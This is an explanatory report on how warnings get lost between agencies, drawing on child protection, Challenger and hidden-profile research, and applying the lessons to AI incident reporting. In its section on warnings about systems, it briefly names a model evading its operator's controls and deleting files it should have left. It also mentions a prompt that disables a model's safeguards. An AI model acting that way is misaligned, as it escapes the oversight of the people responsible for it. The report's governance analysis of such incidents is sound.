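# Lessons from failures of information sharing between agencies for AI incident reporting

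## Who holds warnings and who should receive them

Information sharing between agencies fails when several organisations each hold part of the evidence that someone is in danger, and nobody puts the parts together in time. Child protection is a clear example. A teacher notices that a six-year-old has lost weight and missed nine days of term. The family doctor has recorded two missed appointments. Police officers have been to the flat twice after neighbours heard shouting, and a housing officer knows that a new man has moved in. Each fact could have an innocent explanation. Anyone who saw them all might send a social worker that afternoon, but the people who know them work for four organisations with separate records and may never have spoken to one another. British inquiries have described similar cases for fifty years. Companies that build and run AI systems now face a similar problem. A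 developer, a business using the developer's model, an outside tester and a police force can each know something about a danger that none of them can judge alone.

A warning is any information suggesting that serious harm may follow, whether or not anyone recognises it as one. The missed school days were a warning even if the teacher thought nothing of them. A warning can fail at any of six steps: someone has to notice it, record it, judge it worth passing on and send it, then the recipient has to understand it and someone has to act on it.

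### How child protection works in England

An agency is a public body with a part in protecting people, such as a police force, school, health service or council social care department. The Department for Education's *Working Together to Safeguard Children 2026* (2026) sets out most of the duties that agencies in England have towards children. The council, the local NHS board that plans health care, and the chief constable share responsibility for the safeguarding arrangements in each area. Other people have most of the direct contact with children. Midwives and health visitors see babies at home, teachers see older children most weekdays, and police officers see what happens at night. Probation staff may know about a man in the household whom the other agencies have never met. The Department's premise is that no one practitioner can have the full picture, and it tells staff not to assume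 that somebody else will pass on a concern.

Agencies usually pass on a concern through a referral, a message asking another agency to assess or act on it. Referrals about children go to the council's children's social care department. Within one working day, the department should acknowledge the referral and a manager with a social work qualification should decide what happens next. That may be emergency protection, an assessment of whether the family needs help, a child protection investigation, or no further action by the council. Whether an organisation passes on a concern or acts on it depends heavily on its threshold, the level of seriousness or certainty the concern must reach. The council must investigate once it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm. Social workers call this a section 47 enquiry, after the part of the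 Children Act 1989 that contains the duty.

Before deciding whether to start a section 47 enquiry, the council should hold a strategy discussion with at least the police and a health practitioner, and often with whoever made the referral, to pool what they know. The police then decide whether there are grounds for a criminal case, but the council decides whether to start the enquiry. The law has in effect settled who owns the risk, because a named body has accepted responsibility for making sure someone assesses the risk and deals with it. The assessment may take up to 45 working days from the referral. If social workers confirm the concern, they call a conference of relatives and professionals, normally within 15 working days of the strategy discussion, to agree a plan for keeping the child safe.

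The council should also tell the sender of a warning what it did in response. If a case falls below the threshold, the council should normally explain why, and a referrer who still disagrees should take the matter higher. These steps are what should happen, but they may not always be followed.

A separate process begins when a child dies or suffers serious harm and the council knows or suspects abuse or neglect. The council has five working days to notify the national Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel. On the notification form, which the Department explains in *Serious Incident Notification* (2025), the council must record whether the police, health services or other agencies knew the child. The local partners then have 15 working days to complete a rapid review and decide whether to hold a case review, a formal examination of how agencies handled the case. They should finish the case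 review within six months. Case reviews are now officially called "child safeguarding practice reviews"; older ones are called "serious case reviews". The Panel can also commission a national review. Reviewers look for lessons and leave discipline and prosecution to others. Local partners may choose to study near misses, but they do so outside the formal system, so the official record consists almost entirely of cases that ended in death or serious harm.

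Parliament changed some of these arrangements in April 2026 through the *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026), which contains a section on information sharing and consistent identifiers for children. The law firm Stone King's *Major legislative update* (2026) describes the identifier as a single number meant to stop important safeguarding information from getting lost. With one number per child, a school and a hospital could match their records without relying on the spelling of a surname.

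### How public protection works

Police, probation and prison services in England and Wales jointly manage certain convicted offenders in the community through a statutory system called Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA). The Ministry of Justice's *Multi-Agency Public Protection Arrangements (MAPPA) Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) reports that the system covered 97,050 offenders on 31 March 2025. All but 1,411 were at Level 1, where one agency manages the offender under its ordinary procedures. The agencies hold regular joint meetings only for offenders at Levels 2 and 3.

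The UK's Prevent programme deals with people who may have committed no crime. Under a 2015 Act, schools, councils and other public bodies must have due regard to the need to stop people from being drawn into terrorism, and their staff refer anyone they worry is at risk of this. A local multi-agency group called a Channel panel arranges support for those whom officials assess as vulnerable.

Each of these systems has its own entry criteria. MAPPA generally takes people with a conviction, Prevent takes people who seem to be moving towards terrorism, and child protection takes children at risk of significant harm. A person can alarm several agencies without clearly meeting any of these criteria. For example, officials had closed three Prevent referrals about the teenager who killed three girls at Southport in July 2024.

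### Who sees what around an AI system

Someone using an AI product is often dealing with the last company in a line of several. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) traces this line for companies subject to European Union law. A developer trains a model. Another company may build a general product around it, as Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's GPT models. A cloud company may host the model and rent out access. A smaller firm may then adjust the model with its own data, connect it to a library of documents and sell the result to a deployer, the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital or a bank. The smaller firm may have a contract with the cloud company but not with the developer. AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling on other software, make the line longer. An agent may query an outside web service during a task, and the people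 who run that service may not know that a medical or financial system now depends on it.

The developer has the widest view. It knows how it trained the model and what its own tests found, and if it runs the model on its own servers, it can spot the same failure across thousands of unrelated customers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of monitoring: fast automatic filters on inputs and outputs, slower checks on whatever the filters flag, and periodic searches of the logs. But the developer rarely learns what happened after the model was used. For example, it can read that a user asked about doses of a drug, but it cannot see whether anyone took the drug.

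Companies that build on the model know which instructions, data and tools they added, and these may well be the source of the fault. Deployers know which staff rely on the system, what they do with its output and which customers have complained. Users know what the product told them and what happened as a result, and for some harms they are the only people who know. In one analysis that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. These incidents include ordinary service faults, so the figure is only a rough guide to how many injuries monitoring would miss.

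Outside evaluators deliberately provoke models, often before release, and can compare one developer's model with another's, but they see little of everyday use. A regulator can compare reports from rival companies, which no company can do, though it depends on what those companies send or what it has the power to demand. The police can't see the conversations unless somebody passes them on, but they do know about previous convictions, emergency calls to an address, and who owns a gun. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. The Department for Education tells teachers and nurses nearly the same thing about children.

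### What counts as an incident

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Definitions differ on where to draw the line between the two. Suppose a hospital's AI system recommends ten times the right dose and a nurse catches the error. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted a definition in 2024 that requires actual harm, so under it this would not be an incident. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, accept "near harm" events and would include it. Legislators have adopted other definitions.

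Sidhu and colleagues, who compared these definitions, also point out that nobody has settled whether one fault in one model that produces the same bad advice in a thousand clinics counts as one incident or a thousand. They note that mature high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, because a near miss exposes a weakness before anyone is hurt. They found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI.

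### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three terms in its title, which people often use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among organisations, whether or not anything has gone wrong. It runs in several directions and depends largely on trust. Incident reporting is formal, one-way notice of a particular event to a designated authority, and is usually required by law. Incident response is the work of containing the damage and recovering from it, done mostly by the affected developer under time pressure.

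When a developer discovers a prompt that disables its model's safeguards, telling other developers is information sharing. If someone has already used the prompt to cause serious harm, notifying the authorities is incident reporting. Closing accounts and repairing the safeguards is incident response.

The Forum argues for keeping these apart because companies will say less in a sharing scheme if taking part can trigger legal duties, and because a very broad reporting rule could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. It would therefore leave most near misses to voluntary channels. The Forum's members are the companies that mandatory rules would bind, so they have an obvious interest in narrow rules. The argument may still be right, but a near miss in a voluntary channel reaches an authority only if a company chooses to send it. The Forum also warns that vague schemes fail when "no one has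 been clearly designated to receive or act on" a type of information, and a duty to report does not by itself give the recipient the staff to respond.

The Frontier Model Forum runs its own sharing scheme, under an agreement that its members signed in March 2025. The scheme covers flaws in models, threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. On a plain reading, these categories don't cover news of a customer who seems to be planning a murder without doing anything to the model. So far only the six member companies take part, which leaves out deployers, regulators and police forces. In slides for a US government workshop in May 2026, the Forum says that it has no role in mandatory incident reporting.

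### Warnings about systems and warnings about people

That customer illustrates a distinction that discussions of AI incidents tend to blur. Some warnings are about a system: the model gave out dangerous instructions, deleted files it should have left alone, or evaded its operator's controls. Others are about a person, such as a user who appears likely to hurt somebody. The same monitoring team may find both kinds, but they need different recipients because the police cannot repair a model and an AI regulator cannot send someone to a user's home.

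Warnings about faults and warnings about people also differ in what they must contain. An engineer can often describe a fault without naming any user, but a warning about a person is useless without a name or an address. If that warning is mistaken, the police may visit an innocent person because of something they typed in private. The danger also spreads differently, since a fault may be present in every copy of the model, while a dangerous user is one person who can open an account with a competitor the day after a ban.

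Some events call for both warnings. If a user asks a model for help attacking a school and the model provides it, the police need to know who the user is, and the developer's engineers need to know why the safeguards failed. Other developers could use the wording of the request, with the user's name removed.

| Role | Protecting children and the public | Warning about an AI system | Warning about an AI user |
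|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the first signs | Teacher, doctor, health visitor, police officer | User, deployer, developer, outside evaluator | Developer or deployer, through monitoring |
| Receives the warning and decides what to do | Council social care; police and probation for offenders | Developer, regulator | Police |
| Studies the case afterwards | Local safeguarding partners, national Panel | Developer, regulator, public incident databases | Police or a public inquiry |

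These parallels are loose. A teacher has known the child for months, while a monitoring team has only what a stranger typed. The council must by law look into suspected significant harm, and the schools and clinics that send it referrals do not compete with it for customers. Whether the cases are similar enough for the lessons to apply is an empirical question.

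## Why a warning can be lost between organisations: the theory

Reviews of children's deaths regularly blame poor communication between professionals. In *Understanding Communication in Child Protection Networks*, Reder and Duncan (2003) define communication as a process in which one person passes information to another and the second person understands it. An agency can therefore send a warning promptly and in full but still fail to communicate if the recipient doesn't understand it.

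Suppose a nurse rings a social worker about a boy with a bruised arm, and adds that his mother says he fell off a swing. The nurse mentions the swing because she doesn't believe the story. The social worker hears all of this but misses the warning, notes that the hospital has an explanation for the bruise, and closes the file.

Reder and Duncan trace such failures to the meaning each person gives to a message, which depends on several layers of context. One is the recipient's working conditions. A social worker with forty open cases may listen for reasons not to open another. Relations between agencies also matter, since staff may discount warnings from a hospital that they think exaggerates. Relations with the family can have a similar effect, as when a health visitor who has spent a year winning a mother's trust hears a concern about her as an unfair accusation. Thompson (2022), in *So,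 what is this thing we call 'information'?*, argues that people involved in referrals tend to assume that what counts as information for one person counts for everyone. A receptionist may see a missed appointment as just a gap in the diary, but someone who knows the child has a bruise may see it as a cause for concern.

Reder and Duncan's remedy is to train everyone in child protection in a "communication mindset" as a core skill, with exercises that make staff more alert to how a message may sound to the person receiving it. Child protection had mostly relied on written procedures instead. *Knowledge and networks*, a book chapter on cooperation between professionals, describes how successive inquiries led to this reliance, on the assumption that children would be safe as long as staff followed the procedures. The chapter criticises this approach for greatly oversimplifying the link between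 having knowledge and using it. A procedure can require a nurse to ring a social worker, but it can't easily ensure that the social worker recognises the nurse's doubt.

### Six steps

A warning depends on six steps, from noticing a problem to acting on it. Sending the warning and understanding it are only two of these steps. If any step fails, the warning has no effect.

Suppose each of the six steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time. The chance that all six succeed is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 per cent. If each succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance falls to 26 per cent. The system would then lose about three warnings in four, even though an inspector who examined any single step would find that it usually worked.

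The same calculation shows that reforming only one step may achieve little. If a new law made staff send every warning they judged worth sending, and the other five steps stayed at 80 per cent, the share of warnings that led to action would rise only from 26 to 33 per cent. Raising all six steps to 90 per cent would roughly double the share, to 53 per cent. These figures illustrate the mechanism but don't estimate how many warnings agencies lose, because real steps won't have equal success rates.

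### When every sign is weak

Agencies can also lose a warning even when everyone behaves sensibly, because of the threshold for passing it on. Suppose one child in 1,000 is in serious danger. Four agencies each notice one sign about the same child, and each sign is five times as likely to appear if the child is in danger. The odds of danger start at 1 to 999, and each independent sign multiplies them by five.

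| Signs known | Odds of danger | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| One | 5 to 999 | 0.5% |
| Two | 25 to 999 | 2.4% |
| Three | 125 to 999 | 11% |
| Four | 625 to 999 | 38% |

Suppose each agency passes on a concern only if it puts the risk above 10 per cent. Each has one sign and correctly estimates the risk at about 0.5 per cent, so none of them passes anything on. Their combined evidence implies a 38 per cent risk, and combining the signs from any three of them would have been enough to cross the threshold.

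A threshold of 10 per cent might be reasonable for starting an investigation. An agency that investigates at exactly that level accepts nine unnecessary investigations for each necessary one. But telling a colleague is much less burdensome than investigating a family, so the threshold for passing on a concern should usually be lower than the threshold for acting on it. Agencies that use one threshold for both will not pass on weak signs.

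The calculation depends on the four signs being independent. Suppose a neighbour tells the school she has heard screaming, the school mentions it to the family doctor, the doctor tells the health visitor, and the neighbour repeats her story to a housing officer. Four files now contain a concern about the child, but all four come from one report, and the risk is still about 0.5 per cent. A social worker who counted the files as four separate signs would overestimate the risk by a factor of nearly eighty. Signs can also be linked by an innocent cause. If a mother is seriously ill, her child may miss both school and medical appointments, and the second absence adds little evidence of danger to the first.

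An organisation that passes on a warning should therefore state who saw or heard the problem first-hand and who is repeating what somebody else told them. Otherwise, the recipient can't tell whether the right figure is 38 per cent or 0.5 per cent.

In practice, professionals judge a child's risk without putting a number on it. *Collaborating across the threshold* (2017), based on interviews with 18 teachers, nurses and social workers, describes teachers and nurses who were often unsure whether a concern was serious enough for a formal referral. One trainee nurse wondered whether a boy's clothes were dirty because he was neglected or because he liked painting. Teachers also worried about how a referral that proved unfounded would affect the family and their own relationship with the parents.

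### The case against sharing more

Those teachers had a point, because a system that passes on more warnings also passes on more false alarms. When the danger is rare, false alarms can far outnumber real warnings, even if the people raising the alarm are fairly accurate.

Suppose officials screen 100,000 people, 100 of whom are dangerous. Their test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous people and 5 per cent of the rest, so it flags 80 people correctly and 4,995 wrongly. Fewer than 2 per cent of the people it flags are dangerous, and it misses 20 dangerous people.

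The officials cast suspicion on about 62 harmless people for each dangerous person they flag. Some of those harmless people may be visited by the police or a social worker, and some may stop confiding in their doctor. The dangerous people also get less scrutiny. If staff have time to investigate only 500 of the 5,075 people flagged, and have no way to choose between them, they will reach about eight of the 80 dangerous ones. If the agencies had sent fewer and better warnings, the same staff might have found more of them.

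Thompson reports that children's social care services received 657,800 referrals in 2013–14, 11 per cent more than in the previous year, while resources were shrinking. Defensive recording can add to the load. One teacher in *Collaborating across the threshold* wanted the school to be covered if social workers became involved later, and said, "I just record everything even if it's nothing". Anyone looking for the important entries then has more to read.

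Supporters of sharing can reply that a flag should lead to a second look, and that information from other agencies helps most at that stage. If officials give all 5,075 flagged people another check, equally accurate and independent of the first, 64 dangerous people and about 250 harmless ones remain flagged. One in five of them is dangerous, up from one in 63 after the first check. But the second check also wrongly clears 16 dangerous people.

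Both arguments rest on the same rule of probability, and one example can illustrate both. Suppose each of the four agencies' signs appears in half of the children who are in danger and in a tenth of those who are not. Among 100,000 children, 100 of them in danger, about 16 will show all four signs, and six of those 16 will be in danger. That list is short and useful, but producing it takes some 40,000 messages, because each agency sees its own sign in about 10,000 children. The recipient must be able to match the messages by child and spot the ones that repeat each other. A recipient who reads them one by one has 40,000 concerns, each with a risk of half of one per cent. Even perfect matching leaves 94 of the 100 endangered children off the list, because they never show all four signs.

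Whether more sharing helps therefore depends heavily on what the recipient can do with the extra information. There is little direct evidence that it helps. The Rees Centre at the University of Oxford (2023) thought the logic of better sharing was clear but found no evidence of its effect on child deaths.

### Dangers that build up unnoticed

The calculations so far assume that people recognise a sign when they see one, but often they don't, sometimes for years. To find out why, the sociologist Barry Turner (1976), in *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, compared the public inquiries into three British disasters: the coal tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan, a train's collision with a road transporter at Hixon, and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre. He found that the organisations held rigid beliefs about what was dangerous and brushed aside complaints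 from outsiders. Often a "decoy", a smaller problem that people were busy solving, drew attention away from the larger one. People also struggled to handle complicated information, failed to follow safety regulations, and played down the danger as it emerged.

Turner arranged these findings into a sequence. At first, people share beliefs about hazards and take precautions to match. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misunderstand them. A precipitating event then reveals the hidden problems, and the disaster begins. After the rescue, an inquiry helps people revise their beliefs. Choo (2008), in *Organizational Disasters*, describes how the incubation period perpetuates itself, because people do not act on warnings they fail to recognise, and so the underlying problems get worse.

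Turner called the way knowledge scatters during this period a "variable disjunction of information". Several parties work on one problem but can't get quite the same information about it, so each forms its own interpretation. Two Management Issues articles on his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) quote the idea, *Fukushima a lesson for us all* and *Disaster equals energy plus misinformation*, the second by his widow. Turner expected the problem where goals are vague and nobody has a routine for reaching them. Keeping a child safe is a vaguer goal than keeping a train on time, so the theory seems to fit child protection well.

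Turner also thought that organisations build in some of this blindness deliberately. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, quotes his remark that organisations coordinate their decision-makers by persuading them that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration". Similarly, if a referral form has no space for a vague unease about a stepfather, everyone who fills it in will leave the unease out, and everyone who reads it will assume there was none. Turner added that powerful groups can decide which hazards count, so a complaint may fail because of who makes it.

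The weakness of this work is its evidence. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that investigations examine only the systems that failed. Many organisations may have rigid beliefs and plenty of odd events on record but never suffer a disaster, in which case those features predict disaster less well than they seem to. Turner himself warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight.

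### When the information reaches everyone

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The O-rings, rubber seals between segments of its booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them. The temperature at liftoff was 36°F. In the usual account, NASA managers had put the schedule first, broken the rules on reporting safety concerns and kept bad news from their superiors.

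The sociologist Diane Vaughan found from NASA's documents that managers had followed the rules before the Challenger disaster. *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998) attributes the disaster to mistake rather than misconduct, and partly to what Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The structure of organisations, and of their relations with regulators, stops people from knowing and understanding what others are doing, even if nobody hides anything. Dividing up the work separates people's knowledge. Distance and hierarchy make it harder for those at the top to see what happens below, and specialists' language can be hard for everyone else to understand.

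NASA had tried hard to prevent this. Before each launch it held a Flight Readiness Review, in which the teams responsible for each component circulated their risk assessments and outsiders challenged those assessments. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, so the reviewers could not read everything. They relied on briefings and could challenge only what a team presented. The booster team presented careful, quantitative arguments that the damage to the seals was an acceptable risk, and the reviewers at each level agreed.

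The booster team believed its own arguments. Vaughan describes how some signals looked mixed to engineers at the time, because flights without damage would follow a flight with damaged seals, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the fault. Other signals looked weak, because the damage had come from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage happened so often that it became routine. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalization of deviance.

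Vaughan found the same pattern in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after foam that had broken away during launch struck it. In *System Effects*, which draws on her work for the board that investigated the accident, she writes of the seals and the foam that "Everyone at the agency knew about the two problems and their histories". But people outside the project teams lacked a way to judge the danger for themselves. NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and could not run their own tests. An external panel was more independent but inspected only occasionally. Neither group heard about a problem unless the engineers had already classed it as serious.

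On Vaughan's account, sending people more documents may leave them knowing less. She points out that rules requiring wide distribution can give people so much paper that much of it goes unread, and that the summaries they read instead leave things out. Her argument against mass sharing differs from the false-alarm calculation because in her cases the crucial warning was accurate and the recipients had already seen it.

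Vaughan's evidence is deeper than Turner's but narrower, since it covers only two accidents at one agency and its contractors. A school and a police force have no common chief and no joint review like the one before a launch, so applying her theory to them means extending it. The extension seems modest, because the barriers she describes should be higher between organisations than within one.

### When everyone thinks somebody else will act

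People may also understand a warning but do nothing because they know that others have it too. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Each person feels less obliged to act when others could, and may suppose that one of them already has. Interest in the idea grew after a newspaper wrongly reported that 38 people had seen or heard the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 without helping. Psychologists have since tested the effect in many experiments, mostly on individuals facing a sudden emergency. Applying it to agencies that handle a case over several months requires assuming that staff treat other agencies much as bystanders treat one another.

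If agencies report less when they know others are involved, the harm depends on whether they hold the same warning or different parts of one. Suppose each of four agencies would report a concern 90 per cent of the time if it thought itself alone, but only 60 per cent if it knew the other three were involved. If all four have seen the same bruise, this reluctance hardly matters, because the chance that at least one reports it is still 97 per cent. If each holds a different sign and the council needs all four, the chance that it receives them falls from 66 per cent to 13 per cent.

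The usual remedy is to make one organisation clearly responsible for the risk, as English councils are for children who may be suffering significant harm. This requires no new information, but it can backfire if everyone else stops watching because someone else is responsible.

### Telling the explanations apart

One case can fit several of these theories, but they predict different results if a government changes the system. Two commonly proposed changes are to let every agency read the others' records and to make one named person assess each concern.

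| Explanation | Effect of opening all the records | Effect of naming one person |
|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood messages (Reder and Duncan) | Small: readers still interpret each entry in their own way | Useful if the person rings the sender to check what they meant |
| Weak signs below a threshold | Large, if someone combines the signs and traces their origins | Small, unless weak signs reach the person |
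| Shared false beliefs (Turner) | Small: staff explain away what they find | Small, unless the person comes from outside and doubts the belief |
| Structural secrecy (Vaughan) | Small or harmful: more to read and more reliance on summaries | Small, unless the person can test the evidence independently |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Harmful: everyone knows that others have seen the entry | Large, even with no new information |

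Each theory also leads an investigator to expect different evidence in the files. If the threshold caused the failure, each agency should have one or two minor entries and no record of having told anyone. Under Turner's theory, the files would show odd events going back years, and probably an outsider's complaint that nobody took seriously. If structural secrecy was the cause, the paperwork may be complete and the procedures correctly followed, with every later judgement resting on one early assessment that nobody checked. If the cause was diffusion of responsibility, the files would show that several agencies knew of the danger and that each noted another was dealing with the case.

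## What experiments and studies of daily practice show

In a laboratory, psychologists can control who knows what and see whether a group combines its knowledge. They usually use the hidden-profile task, a decision in which the facts everyone has favour the wrong choice and only the combined facts reveal the right one. Researchers who observe social workers at work cannot control who knows what, but they can follow actual warnings about children.

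### The hidden-profile experiment

Stasser and Titus (1985) introduced the task in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*. They asked 228 students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president, each described by 16 facts. All three candidates had four bad points, but A had eight good points while B and C had four each. The remaining facts were neutral, so a student who saw all the facts should have preferred A. Each student read about the candidates, privately named a favourite and handed the descriptions back. Groups of four then met to agree on a winner.

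In 18 groups, every member had read all the facts. In another 21, the researchers divided the facts so that each member's description made B look better than A, although the four descriptions together contained all the facts.

| | A's good points | A's bad points | B's good points | B's bad points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One member's description | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| All four descriptions combined | 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

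In another 18 groups, two members read descriptions that favoured B and the other two read descriptions that favoured C. Stasser and Titus thought this disagreement might lead members to share more of their information.

Among the fully informed groups, 83 per cent chose A, compared with only 18 per cent of the groups whose members held different facts. Groups with divided facts did no better when their members disagreed at the start. The researchers had told the students that other members might have information they lacked. Where every description favoured B, discussion raised support for B from 61 to 75 per cent. The seven groups with divided facts that chose A each happened to include at least two members who had preferred A before the discussion.

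The students had no obvious reason to hide anything. Stasser and Titus attribute the result partly to how many people know each fact. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he or she knows, a fact known to all four has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, compared with 30 per cent for a fact known to only one. People also tend to recall and argue for whatever supports the option they already favour. After the discussion, members of the groups with divided facts remembered more of the winner's good points than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

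A child protection meeting could fail in the same way. If everyone knows that a mother keeps her appointments and has a tidy flat, somebody will probably say so. If only the school nurse knows about a burn on the boy's hand, the group depends on her to mention it.

### What helps groups pool their facts

Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone had all the information, according to the summary in *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *Consilience* (2026) reports that the groups also discussed substantially more common facts than unique ones. Larger groups tended to talk for longer and to spend more of that time on what everyone already knew, so inviting more people to the meeting is not an obvious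 remedy.

Memory is part of the difficulty. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list two causes: people have too much to remember, and they more easily recall facts that favour the option they first preferred. Stasser and Titus took the descriptions away before the discussion, but when other experimenters let groups consult their information during it, the groups discussed the unshared facts more than the shared ones.

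Disagreement can also help, although the first experiment suggested otherwise. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues asked 135 three-person groups to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members began with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the right candidate, while groups that began in disagreement did better.

But a group can share every fact and still choose badly. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave each person misleading information, then had them read a full exchange of everyone's information. Most still missed the right answer because they gave more credit to facts that fitted their first preference. A social worker who has already decided that a family is coping may likewise discount a late phone call from a school that suggests otherwise. It would be safer for people to see one another's evidence before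 they form a view, as the fully informed students did.

Groups of AI agents also fail at these tasks. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) gave 65 of the tasks to groups built from 15 language models. After discussion the agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. People who tried three of the tasks scored 38.5 per cent after group discussion and 60.4 per cent with all the facts. On 18 tasks, agents running GPT-4.1 scored 3.7 per cent in ordinary discussion but 92.6 per cent when the researchers forced each one to disclose everything in its first message. They scored 80 per cent when a short routine required each agent to offer one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents' weakness was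 in getting facts shared, since they could use the facts once they had them. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better.

### When others could act

Bystander experiments test whether someone who notices a danger does anything about it. In the best-known, published by Darley and Latané in 1968, a student alone in a cubicle heard over an intercom what seemed to be another student having a seizure. Of those who thought nobody else was listening, 85 per cent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others could hear it.

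In 2011, Fischer and colleagues combined the results of later studies, which had more than 7,700 participants in total. People did help less when others were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. One likely reason is that obvious danger leaves less doubt about whether to act. If so, the effect could matter more for a child who often comes to school hungry than for one who arrives with a broken arm.

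### What a laboratory leaves out

Every hidden-profile experiment starts with a meeting, after someone has noticed and recorded the facts, gathered the right people and told them what to decide. The experiments therefore test only some of the six steps on which a warning depends, and in child protection there may be no meeting. Experimenters also design each task so that the facts everyone shares point to the wrong answer. The groups' success rates show how well they handle this problem, but not how often it arises in real cases.

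Professionals have legal duties that students lack, which may make them more forthcoming. Most of the other differences probably make sharing harder for professionals. A student has an hour for one decision, while a social worker may have dozens of families. A student also risks very little by speaking up. Horwath (2007), as summarised in *Facts with feelings* (Lees, 2016), found that professionals could hold back from a referral because they feared aggression from the family or felt guilty about betraying it.

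Laboratory groups are also often made up of strangers. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the suspect in a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups containing people who knew one another did better when each person held clues that nobody else had. The finding supports the common view that staff share more with colleagues they know, though knowing someone socially is different from dealing with them as a member of another organisation.

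Rivalry between institutions may also matter. *Too Much Trust in Group Decisions* compared discussion groups with information markets, in which people pool what they know by trading on the answer. Groups did better unless someone had a conflict of interest, in which case markets did better. Yet participants trusted groups more than markets to uncover a hidden profile. Agencies rarely compete outright, but each has a budget and reputation to protect, and frank discussion may expose its mistakes.

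### Studies of daily practice

There is less evidence from real agencies than the number of official reports might suggest. Feinstein, Hyde-Dryden and colleagues reviewed it for the Rees Centre in *Overcoming Behavioural & Cultural Barriers to Multi-agency Information Sharing*, which the Department for Education commissioned in December 2022. Most of the evidence they found came from small studies in single council areas or from analyses of case reviews. They worked quickly, without a full systematic search, and had no time to consult children or families.

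One large randomised trial placed social workers in schools, covering 291 secondary schools in 21 council areas. School staff valued having a social worker nearby, and some schools sent fuller and better referrals as a result. But the trial found no benefit on its main measure, the rate of section 47 enquiries into suspected significant harm. That measure is hard to interpret, because better sharing could increase enquiries by revealing more children in danger or reduce them by getting help to families sooner. Even so, the trial does not support the idea that closer contact between agencies will by itself make children safer.

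Smaller studies can at least show where warnings get lost. Lees studied one English council that served a city population with high rates of poverty. She spent two weeks in the offices of each of three teams, for about three hours a day, sat in on meetings with other agencies and interviewed 32 staff. One team screened referrals, another made initial assessments, and the third worked with families over a longer period. Most earlier research had looked only at referrals from outside the department, but Lees could also see what happened as cases moved between teams within it.

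The social workers told Lees that they needed clear facts, particularly for court, but also relied on what they sensed about a family. Lees calls what they sensed "emotion information", a term she takes from Kellie Thompson. Thompson's research on referrals to social services found that professionals often investigated further or made a referral because of what she calls "iffy feelings" about a family. To make the referral, they had to translate the feeling into something the receiving organisation would accept. A nurse who doubts a mother's story about a swing might therefore write down the bruise and the story but leave out the doubt.

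Lees found that social workers' feelings about a case were lost each time it passed from one team to another. The computer system gave the screening team 300 words for a family's history, the analysis and the recommendations, which left no room for small details or unease. If someone outside the department called with only a bad feeling about a child, social workers tended to regard the call as an inappropriate referral. Teams disagreed about cases despite the council's written thresholds, because the team receiving a case saw only the facts passed on to it and not the feelings the previous team had acted on.

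In one case, the council was asking a court to approve the adoption of six children whose father had sexually abused one of his daughters. The mother said she had left him. Social workers were sure she hadn't but could not prove it, and halfway through the final hearing they were losing. Then they gained access to the parents' phones and found evidence that the relationship had continued.

The instinct was right in that case, but people are more likely to tell a researcher about hunches that proved correct. A bad feeling may also come from prejudice or from one unpleasant conversation. Lees accepts that feelings need checking and suggests staff treat them as a reason to look for facts. Because she interviewed only social workers, her study can't show what teachers and nurses thought they had conveyed.

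Workload made checking harder. A social worker in the longer-term team said that she went from crisis to crisis, with no time to piece a case together. Some staff applied the threshold very rigidly, which Lees thought helped them justify what they focused on when demand seemed endless. If she is right, a clearer threshold document might not change much, because staff would still need some way to turn work down.

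### Referrals that became contacts

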